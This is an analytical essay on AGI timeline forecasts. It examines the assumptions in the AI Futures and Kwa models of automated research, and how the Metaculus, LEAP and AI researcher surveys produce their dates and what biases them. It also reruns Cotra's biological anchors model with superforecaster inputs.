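The evidence for the doubling time is weaker. Anthropic's surveys went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model behind the second survey was unusually far ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo raised it to five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. If employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time. But the first figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean. Two points that measure different things are a weak basis for a growth rate, and a doubling time of ten months instead of five would move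 the answer from 21 months to 42.

It is also unclear whether uplift can reveal the milestone at all. A reader pointed out that a company whose engineers work 20 times as fast might still produce nothing without them. A member of the group replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the work and will eventually do all of it, so uplift shows how close AI is to that point. That seems reasonable as long as the last few tasks are no harder to automate than the trend suggests. If they are much harder, uplift could pass 20 while companies still can't operate without a few humans.

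### Two equations for automated research

Kwa's model for METR has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It leaves out time horizon and doesn't treat research taste separately. Two equations do the work:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E_hac))

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| S, S′ | Efficiency of algorithms, and how fast it is rising | Fivefold growth a year in January 2026 |
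| L | Human research labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| f | Share of AI research tasks that AI can do | 0.25 to 0.5 in January 2026 |
| α, ζ | How much extra labour and extra computing power add to research | Together 0.8 to 1, with α making up 12% to 35% |
| β | How quickly further improvements get harder | 0.3 to 1 |
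| v | How quickly greater capability leads to automation | 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2 |
| E_hac | Effective compute of an AI that can do half of the tasks | Follows from f in January 2026 |
| σ | Logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 | σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) |

L, C, S and f all change over time, and the logarithms are natural ones.

The first equation describes research. Kwa assumes that once AI can do a task, it does that task much faster than people and never delays them. The human researchers then concentrate on the remaining tasks, which gives a speedup of 1/(1 − f). The speedup is 1.33 when f is 0.25 and 2 when f is 0.5.

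The exponents weaken the feedback. With α at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, making labour 20 times as productive multiplies research output by only 1.8, because the supply of computing power hasn't changed. The last term, S^(1 − β), represents ideas getting harder to find. Once algorithms are ten times as efficient, maintaining the same percentage growth takes twice as much research if β is 0.3, and ten times as much if β is 1.

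The second equation converts effective compute, C × S, into automation. Going from 50% to 73% of tasks takes an e^(1/v)-fold increase, which is between 4.5-fold and 67-fold over Kwa's range. For a rough estimate by hand, we can take the midpoints of the ranges, so that f starts at 0.375 and 1/v is 2.85. Reaching 99% then requires the natural logarithm of effective compute to rise by about 14.6. At the starting growth rate of thirteenfold a year, it rises by about 2.6 a year, so automation reaches 99% after 5.7 years, in the autumn of 2031. Kwa's full calculation, in which growth rates change along the way, gives a median about a year later. The same rough method gives late 2028 at the most favourable ends of the two ranges and 2035 at the least favourable.

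Kwa chose three assumptions to make the date later: tasks can't substitute for one another, automation approaches 100% without ever reaching it, and capability doesn't grow faster than exponentially unless its inputs do. In the AI Futures Model, the automation curve levels off at 105% by default, so it crosses 100% at some finite level of capability. Kwa finds the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. Another of his choices makes the date earlier. His equation multiplies labour by computing power, so unlimited computing power would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. He doubts this matters much over the period in question.

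### How far one parameter can move the date

The most troublesome parameter in the original AI Futures Model sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR's note reports that changing it could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Suppose the inputs grow steadily and each doubling of the horizon requires 90% as much progress as the previous one. The series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10, so infinitely many doublings take ten times as long as the first. If the first takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite in 40 months. At 99%, it takes 400 months, or about 33 years. At 100%, growth is exponential and the horizon is always finite. The choice of percentage matters most to people who think an Automated Coder needs a horizon of many years.

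In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gave 90% weight to faster-than-exponential growth. His main argument is that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, which implies an infinite horizon that an exponential trend would never reach. He also thinks that fewer new skills separate a 100-year task from a 500-year task than separate a one-minute task from a five-minute one. To set the parameter, he wrote down how hard various jumps seemed, without checking what they implied, and then fitted the model's function to those intuitions as well as he could. He gave only a little weight to past data.

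A physicist who commented on the model rejected the main argument. He wrote that any real system is finite, so its horizon could keep growing exponentially past 100 or 1,000 years without becoming infinite, just as chess programs kept improving after they surpassed people. He would keep the exponential growth and assume that an Automated Coder needs a much shorter horizon. The AI Futures Project called this view reasonable and told him which setting would represent it.

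Past data don't settle the dispute. METR's trend has been steeper since 2024, as it would be if growth were faster than exponential. But progress on other benchmarks also sped up, and in December 2025 Kokotajlo thought a more likely cause was that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards for success. With an exponential trend and his other parameters unchanged, his model's date moved from 2029 to 2034. Using the shorter doubling time of recent years brought it back to 2030. So the parameter's effect depends on the other settings, and five years is a fairer estimate of that effect in his version of the model than 21 years.

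Kwa's model has no such parameter, and its dates vary less. The inputs that matter most are β and v. Setting β to 0.9 gives a date of 2034, and slow automation doesn't push the date past 2036 unless 1/v exceeds 3.6. A much later date would require both changes together. The relative importance of labour and computing power hardly affects the date, because both are growing quickly.

An analysis like this covers only the numbers in a model, and changing the model's structure can matter just as much. When the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031 with Lifland's median parameters. Changing the old model's parameters could not have revealed most of that shift. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two of the five years to a smaller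 boost from early automation, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns to research, and one to counting computing power for experiments. Slower projected growth in staff and chips added another year, and new parameter estimates added the last.

The late years of these forecasts deserve particular caution. As a rule of thumb, the group expects a trend to last about as long as it already has, and it says it wouldn't confidently extend METR's trend for 30 years. But its simulations run into the 2050s and beyond, so a 90% date in that period comes mostly from assumptions about what happens after the trend ends.

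### Do three agreeing methods count as three?

The AI Futures Project found the agreement among its three methods surprising and somewhat encouraging. The agreement made Kokotajlo more confident. He described the answers as independent because he had guessed the parameters before seeing the results.

The three methods are less independent than they appear. The same people chose the inputs for all three and influenced one another, as Kokotajlo's doubling time shows. Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters. All three methods also use the same projections of chips and staff, which the group hadn't updated since December. If those projections are too high, all three dates are too early.

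Fast trends would also tend to produce similar dates even if the guesses were poor. Suppose a forecaster is wrong by a factor of ten about the level an Automated Coder requires. If the time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, the date moves by 13 to 15 months. For revenue growing sixfold a year, the date moves by 15 months, and for an uplift gain that doubles every five months, it moves by 17. Three guesses could therefore each be wrong by this much and still give dates within two or three years of one another. Their agreement is little evidence that the trends will continue, which is the assumption most people who expect later dates would question.

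Averaging three methods reduces error less when the methods share errors. Suppose each method is typically wrong by two years. If the errors are independent, the average is typically wrong by about 1.2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by about 1.9 years, so the second and third methods barely improve the estimate. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is probably high because the methods share the same authors and projections.

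Still, the agreement is some evidence for the forecast, because the methods could have given dates ten years apart, which would have exposed a serious problem with at least one of them. The comparison also makes the forecast less dependent on time horizon, whose weaknesses the group knew well. Kwa's model is a somewhat better check because he is outside the group and left out time horizon, but he based it on the AI Futures Model and took many of his values from other forecasters. Controlled trials of uplift, repeated every few months, would be more useful than another model with the same inputs.

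### The case for explicit guesses

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* states that only some of its parameter values are based on data and the others on intuition. It argues that people who forecast without a model must weigh the same considerations in their heads, where nobody else can examine them. With a model, a critic can change a number that seems wrong and see whether the date moves. The modellers also say that this shows them which disagreements are worth arguing about, since many have little effect on the result.

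The exchange with the physicist supports this defence, because the two sides traced their disagreement to one setting and one threshold within a few messages. The table of uplift forecasts supports it too. A reader who trusts METR's trial more than Anthropic's survey can see from the table that this adds about a year to Kokotajlo's date, which doesn't by itself justify a date in the 2040s.

The defence is weaker for assumptions that the modellers don't know they have made. The group didn't realise that its *AI 2027* model ignored diminishing returns until it built a replacement. Having everything written down made the mistake possible to find, but the model's dates were public for months before the correction. The August update fixed another omission, the time needed to retrain an AI before it benefits from better algorithms. Halstead adds in a footnote that "there might be similar things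 we haven't thought of yet".

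## How does a crowd produce a date, and what can distort it?

A crowd's forecast is harder to check than a model's. It depends on who answered and on how the organiser worded the question and combined the answers, but readers usually see only the combined date.

### Metaculus

Metaculus users can propose and answer questions, but moderators choose and edit the proposals, and only administrators can declare an outcome. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, forecasters explain their reasoning in comments and refine their estimates as they learn from one another.

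Metaculus bases its main forecast, the Community Prediction, on a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question with 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 70%, in that order, and the site gives them weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. (The real weights are different.) The ordinary median is 30%, but the two newest forecasts have 9 of the 15 units of weight, so the weighted median is 60%. The crowd's forecast can therefore follow the news even if many people never update their answers.

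Metaculus has also used an algorithm that gives more weight to forecasters with good records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100% (*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*). Overall, it did only slightly better than the Community Prediction, with a Brier score of 0.122 against 0.127 in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, though the gap could be larger in some categories, including AI.

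Forecasters earn a positive score for doing better than chance and a negative one for doing worse. *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores, new leaderboard* describes a leaderboard that adds up these scores across questions, so people rise by forecasting well on many of them. Someone who wants to climb it soon has more reason to work on questions that resolve this year than on one about AGI.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

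The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and asks it five or six questions roughly once a month. To find experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, the institute invited heavily cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy organisations, and let them recommend others. By the end of the third survey, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts had taken part. The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc., which keeps a list of them.

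| Group | People | Pay per survey | Median time per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $166.67 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83.33 | 90 minutes |
| Public | About 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes |

The Institute also offers prizes for accurate forecasts and for good written explanations. It uses the Brier score for probabilities. When it asks for a quartile or a median, it uses a different rule, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes:

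Penalty = τ × (outcome − forecast) if the outcome is higher than the forecast

Penalty = (1 − τ) × (forecast − outcome) if the outcome is lower

Here τ is 0.25 for the lower quartile, 0.5 for the median and 0.75 for the upper quartile. Suppose a panellist gives 2035 as the lower quartile for a milestone. The penalty is 0.75 for each year the milestone comes before 2035 and 0.25 for each year it comes after. Moving the answer a year later lowers the expected penalty only if the panellist thinks there is more than a 75% chance that the milestone comes after 2035. So panellists minimise their expected penalty by giving their real lower quartile.

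Forecasts can't be scored for accuracy until somebody knows the outcome. For questions without good data, the Institute plans to ask the panel for its best estimate of the truth when the date arrives. It may also score some forecasters against one another. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) proposes one such method, reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' judgments. The Institute didn't use such methods in the first three surveys. It also hopes to identify who is accurate on near-term questions and then look at those people's long-run forecasts. That would help only if skill at forecasting next year carries over to forecasting 2040, which nobody has yet been able to test on this panel.

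### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had published in any of six leading venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 2,778 of them took part, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI's dangers wouldn't be especially likely to accept. Respondents were paid about $50 regardless of how accurate their forecasts turn out to be.

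The team put most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so each person saw only part of the survey. It also split respondents at random between two ways of giving a forecast. Some gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within a fixed number of years, and others gave the number of years until that probability would reach a fixed level.

AI Impacts hadn't published the 2024 results when it wrote the *FAQ*. Another 2025 survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, was 53% larger, but its response rate was only 4% and it didn't ask for forecasts. A reader who wants a crowd date more recent than 2023 has to use LEAP, where most of the experts aren't computer scientists.

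### Why pooling works, and when it fails

One person may expect AGI too soon because they work with the best models every day, and another too late because they remember earlier disappointments. If such errors are unrelated, many of them cancel out in the average. If everybody makes the same error, none of it cancels. For people who are each typically wrong by σ years, and whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average of N forecasts is:

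Error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

| Number of people | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 3.2 years | 4.4 years | 7.4 years |
| 100 | 1.0 years | 3.3 years | 7.1 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3 years | 3.2 years | 7.1 years |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average of a thousand forecasts is about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones, and at 0.5 it is about as accurate as the average of two. Most crowd forecasts are medians, but shared errors affect medians in much the same way. The large number of people behind a Metaculus date is therefore weak evidence that the date is accurate. Nobody can measure the correlation for AGI dates until AGI arrives, but there are good reasons to think it is well above zero.

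A crowd's forecast can be distorted because people often start from the same number. LEAP asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and told panellists that the current share was about 2%. A later version of the underlying study put it between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts' median forecast was 18%, which is nine times the figure they were given but only a little over four times the revised midpoint. If panellists chose a growth factor and applied it to the figure they were given, their forecasts were all too low by the same proportion, and adding more panellists would not have corrected the error. It is not known how many of them reasoned this way.

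A shared reference class has the same effect. LEAP panellists who expected slow progress often cited self-driving cars, which have taken more than 15 years and over $100 billion. Others cited the decades that computers and the internet took to change daily life. If self-driving cars turn out to be a poor comparison for AI research, everyone who relied on them will be wrong in the same direction.

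Forecasters also read the same news, and when many of them rely on one source, their agreement adds no evidence beyond what that source provides. When LEAP asked whether AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, the optimists most often cited a January 2025 interview in which the head of Google DeepMind said his company was close to solving one.

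LEAP's experts come from four professional groups, but their forecasts don't seem to differ much. The Institute compared the groups' forecasts in 408 pairings and found statistically significant differences in 32, or 7.8%, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. This agreement may not be independent confirmation, because the groups may just have seen the same charts. The groups are also small enough that the tests could have missed real differences.

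### Wording and selection

The best-known effect of wording is the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey between the forecast dates for machines outperforming people at every task and for the full automation of all occupations. AI Impacts assigned versions of its questions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. One of the LEAP report's authors has argued that people can reasonably treat the two milestones as different. The gap may be so large because "occupations" makes people picture a particular surgeon or teacher, and all the obstacles to replacing them, while "tasks" is more abstract.

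Wording doesn't always matter this much. The same survey had several versions of a question about the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. A forecast based on one wording may be as sensitive to it as the 2047 and 2116 dates were, and the only way to find out is to ask in at least two ways, as AI Impacts does.

Selection is easier to check when the organiser knows who declined. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes the risks of advanced AI seriously, made up 14% of the experts LEAP invited but 28% of those who responded. Employees of top AI companies made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. When the Institute gave more weight to underrepresented groups and less to overrepresented ones, its main results barely changed.

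That is reassuring, but weighting corrects only for traits the organiser has recorded. If economists who find AI boring are less likely to join, giving extra weight to the economists who did join won't supply the missing opinions.

A complete response to the researcher survey would probably have given an earlier date for human-level AI. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected human-level AI earlier. AI Impacts also tested whether worried researchers had inflated the estimates of risk. Among people who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median risk was still 5%. This check covers only the risk estimates, so it doesn't show that the dates are unbiased.

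Nobody can calculate a response rate for Metaculus, because there is no list of people who could have answered. Metaculus names effective altruism and AI among its main subjects, so it probably attracts people who already take advanced AI seriously. These users may give earlier dates than a random group of equally skilled forecasters would, but they may also know more about AI.

### Distant questions and old answers

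A $100 prize paid in 2050 is worth about $31 today at an interest rate of 5%, so few forecasters will choose their AGI date with that money in mind. LEAP's question about how important AI will be by 2040 has no prize for accuracy, because the Institute considers it too subjective to score. The Institute instead offered ten $200 prizes for the best explanations.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites research in which forecasters were more accurate when a proper scoring rule determined their reward. But the superforecasters spent twice as long on each survey as the experts for half the pay, so money isn't the only motive. The more likely problem is that people with little to gain from careful thought will repeat a familiar date, which makes the crowd's errors more correlated.

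Scoring people against one another would reward them sooner, but it has a similar weakness. If I expect everyone else to start from a well-known published date, I can score well by staying close to it, even if I have good reasons to think it's wrong.

Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them, so AI as a whole had advanced less than the score suggested.

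LEAP's spring 2026 survey became outdated while it was still open. When it began on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert had forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged when it published the results.

This could also have delayed the experts' date for an eight-hour horizon, but not by much. The experts' date is more than three years later than the AI Futures Project's trend implies, and going from 1.5 hours to 3.1 is about one doubling, which accounts for less than five months of that gap. Most of the experts must have either expected growth to slow or not extrapolated the trend at all.

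The Institute plans to ask its recurring questions once a year, so an outdated forecast can remain the panel's official answer for months. Metaculus forecasters can update at any time, and the site gives less weight to those who don't. The researcher survey is the most likely of the three to be out of date, since people still quote dates that its respondents gave in 2023.

### Rules that drift from the concept

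A forecasting question needs a precise scoring rule, which may not match what people want to know. LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems depends on a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems. Several panellists gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Others considered only whether AI would be good enough at mathematics, so the pooled forecast combines answers to two different questions.

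The rule can also give a misleading outcome, because the answer for the end of 2027 will be "no" if AI has helped to solve one of the problems by then but the Clay Institute has not reported the solution.

In another case, LEAP panellists interpreted a question about AI in schools in opposite ways, and the Institute left it out of the analysis. Metaculus can annul a question if events overturn one of its assumptions, or declare the outcome ambiguous if the facts are unclear. Forecasters receive no score in either case, which is fair to them but removes some of the most confusing questions from their records.

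### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

In its first survey, the Institute described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and write novels that a publisher would accept.
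- **Rapid progress:** AI can outperform every freelance programmer, finish years of research in months or less, and run a company as well as a very good chief executive.

The experts then estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. Their average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate. In November 2025, the first edition of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

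Within days, Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. Metaculus forecasters, for instance, didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032, although their question was more detailed than the scenario. Panellists who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario that described their view, and seeing so much progress labelled "slow" could have raised everyone's expectations.

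Bouchard cited an earlier Institute survey on human extinction by 2100 as evidence that wording can matter enormously. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples of other unlikely events. A LEAP author replied that tiny probabilities are a special case, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The Institute asked the scenario question in only one way, so the size of any wording effect is unknown.

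Bouchard also made two objections to the reporting. The first was that the Institute had left out the words "best matching", which it quickly agreed to restore. The second was that a forecast share of votes isn't a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

The forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then separated three questions that the report had confused:

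1. How likely is rapid progress?
2. How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
3. What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The Institute asked for the share of the panel, but described it in a footnote as the probability of the panel's choice and reported the answers in the main text as the probability of rapid progress.

These questions have different answers even for somebody who reasons perfectly. Take a panellist who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. Suppose they expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. (These numbers are close to titotal's.) The expected share is then:

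0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

The Institute scores this kind of answer by its squared error, so 35% is also the answer with the best expected score. If the Institute used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, because the panellist thinks that share is the more likely one.

The calculation also works in reverse, and it shows that the reported 23% is consistent with very different probabilities of rapid progress. If panellists expected shares of 85% and 20%, an answer of 23% implies that they thought rapid progress was about 5% likely. If they expected 70% and 0%, it implies about 33%. The answer equals the probability only in special cases, such as when a panellist expects the whole panel to agree and be right.

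Even this assumes that people answered the question they were asked. The scenarios ran to more than three pages and didn't repeat the question at the end, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The Institute's own report had mixed up the three questions, so titotal thought that many other respondents probably had too.

The Institute defended asking about the panel's votes because they can be counted in 2030, while a forecast of "rapid progress" can't be scored objectively. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that the question is useful even when a panellist is stubborn, because someone who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still predict what others will say. titotal replied that one number mixes a person's view of AI with their view of the panel, and suggested asking for both separately. Karger also said that each of the report's five main findings had other support, and titotal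 agreed that the error didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

By 2 December the Institute had corrected the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The corrected sentence is true, but it doesn't show what the experts believed about AI. Anyone who still quotes 23% as the experts' probability of rapid progress is repeating the error.

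The Institute asked a clearer AGI question in spring 2026. Panellists were asked for the probability of a majority verdict, so they no longer had to turn their uncertainty into a share of votes.

The Institute's summaries have drawn at least one other complaint. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a blog post had made superforecasters sound more "bullish" about AI forecasting than the full report did. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the reputation of human forecasters, but it is still sensible to check the full question before quoting a summary.

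### Why panellists expect slow or fast progress

LEAP's written explanations are useful partly because they show how panellists understood the questions. Panellists wrote 1.7 million words in the first three surveys, including over 600,000 by experts and superforecasters. The Institute's analysis describes common arguments about the three scenarios but doesn't count how many people made each one.

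Those who expected rapid progress mostly pointed out that larger models, more data and more computing power had steadily improved AI, and that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated the gains. Many also thought that AI would soon speed up its own development, the same feedback loop that drives the models of Kwa and the AI Futures Project. Some accepted that energy and chips were scarce but expected competing companies and countries to pay for more of both.

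Those who expected slow progress often doubted that language models could reach even the moderate scenario without a fundamentally new technology. They thought AI would remain unreliable on complex work, and that good training data, computing power and especially energy would run short. Panellists agreed most about the limits of robotics. Even some who expected rapid progress elsewhere thought robotics would lag, and a roboticist warned that sensors and communication delays would hold robots back however good their software became. These limits matter for the scenario question, which included robots, but much less for the Institute's later AGI question, which covers only non-physical work.

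The Institute had told panellists to consider what AI could do, whether or not anybody used it, but some gave reasons that were about adoption. One argued that radical change in major systems takes longer than four or five years, and that unexpected barriers would keep better AI from producing improvements. That is a good reason to expect slow adoption, but it is weak evidence about capability. If many panellists reasoned this way, LEAP's answers about capability are partly forecasts of adoption, and comparing them with a model of AI research exaggerates the disagreement.

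Other panellists agreed about the trend but matched it to different scenarios. One who favoured the moderate scenario and one who favoured the rapid scenario both cited METR's time horizon, and both expected that by about 2030 AI would be doing software tasks that take people weeks or months. The first thought this "mostly seems like the moderate progress world", while the second took it as a sign of AGI.

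## Do they disagree about the inputs or about the model?

People can accept the same trend and still expect different things from it, as the LEAP panellists who cited METR's time horizon did. To find out why a crowd's forecast differs from a model's, an analyst can put the crowd's numbers into the model and run it again. If the model then produces the crowd's date, the difference came only from the inputs. Any remaining gap comes from something those inputs don't cover.

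The biological anchors model estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI). In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to replace Cotra's forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms in that model with a crowd's.

### The tournament and its questions

The crowd's forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI and other fields, including nuclear weapons, biosecurity and climate change. According to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. Forecasters argued in writing within teams, and each team summarised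 its reasoning. The tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Earlier that year, Tetlock and two co-authors had argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to questions about existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

Three of the 172 questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model. They asked about the lowest price of computing power, the cost of computation in the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training an AI to classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each one. Hadshar calculated growth rates from their median answers for the first and last years. For example, a rise from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050 is a doubling every 8.4 years.

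| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

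The 2.5 years for Cotra's spending allows for growth slowing down after 2040.

None of the questions matched Cotra's inputs exactly. The tournament question used a chip's retail price at launch, while Cotra assumed that big companies pay a half to a third of that, which explains much of the difference in operations per dollar. She also counted savings specific to machine learning, such as less precise arithmetic, so her price of computation falls faster. She assumed that the most expensive training run is usually unreleased and costs two to eight times as much as the published record. The tournament's spending question covered unreleased models too, but forecasters didn't mention them. Multiplying their $35 million forecast by eight still gives only $280 million.

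The algorithm question is the worst match for the model's input. It covered one narrow task until 2030, but Hadshar had to apply the answer until 2100. Cotra expected faster progress on narrow tasks than towards TAI, and had assumed slower progress in her own estimates to allow for this. When Hadshar made a similar adjustment, lengthening the crowd's figure from 1.6 years to about 2.7, the model's output barely changed.

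### What the crowd's inputs change

With Cotra's inputs, the model gives a 46% chance that a developer can afford the computation for TAI by 2050. With the superforecasters' median inputs, the chance falls to 20% and the median date is about 40 years later.

| Inputs to Cotra's model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | About 2050 |
| Superforecasters', most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
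| Superforecasters', median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters', most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

In the aggressive and conservative rows, all the inputs are at the same end of the superforecasters' 90% range, so the model fell short of Cotra's result even with very favourable assumptions from this crowd. The experts' median inputs gave similar results to the superforecasters', although the experts' most aggressive inputs gave 51% by 2050. Only 14 to 21 experts answered each question.

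The inputs matter so much because differences between them compound. Multiplying operations per dollar by the cost of the largest run gives about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 2025 with Cotra's inputs, and about 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2024 with the crowd's. At the doubling times in the table, Cotra's largest run reaches a few times 10³³ operations by 2050. The crowd's reaches only 1.7 × 10²⁸, which is over 100,000 times less and only four or five times what Cotra expected in 2025. This leaves out algorithms, on which the crowd was more optimistic. The probability falls only from 46% to 20% because Cotra's estimates of the computation needed were spread over so many orders of magnitude.

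Hadshar found that spending growth contributed more to the difference than any other input. Cotra worked backwards from what a company could afford in 2040. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and might borrow several times that, so she thought one of them could spend about $100 billion on a final training run. Many tournament forecasters instead started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. One team thought training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years. Forecasters also cited cost-cutting at technology companies and a shortage of training text as reasons to expect low spending.

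### Which inputs look better now

In 2023, Hadshar compared Cotra's inputs and the crowd's with estimates by Epoch AI. The crowd's figure for the largest training run in 2024 was already too low, even though the crowd made its forecast after Cotra and for an earlier year. It was too soon to judge Cotra's forecast of $1 billion.

Epoch AI has since estimated that xAI spent $490 million on training Grok 4, which came out in 2025. That is about half of Cotra's figure and 14 times the crowd's. It also exceeds the $300 million or so that the crowd expected in 2050. The estimate for Grok 4 relies on vague public statements by xAI, but the crowd's forecast would still be too low even if the estimate were far too high. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained in 2024, Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying the three lowest values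 still gives $130 million.

Cotra's forecasts were also too high, though by less. She thought it quite likely that somebody would spend $80 million on a training run by the end of 2021, but Epoch put the largest run at $60 million in 2023. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's cost estimates, which cover only some models, and shows the record still in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026. Developers had the money for more expensive runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and training in 2024, but Epoch found that final training runs take only a small fraction of such budgets.

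Spending has also grown faster than either side expected. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. Poleg's chart shows a tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, or a doubling roughly every year. Cotra's expected doubling time of 2.5 years is much closer to both figures than the crowd's 8.4 years.

Her price forecast is also closer, because the performance a dollar buys has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. But the gains came in spurts as new chips arrived, and three years of data can't show whether a forecast that runs to 2050 or 2100 is right.

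The crowd did better on algorithms. Its forecast halving time of 1.6 years was too slow, but closer than Cotra's range to later estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, a halving time of seven and a half months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates, of six and eight months. The crowd deserves only limited credit, because it was forecasting image classification and the later estimates are for language models.

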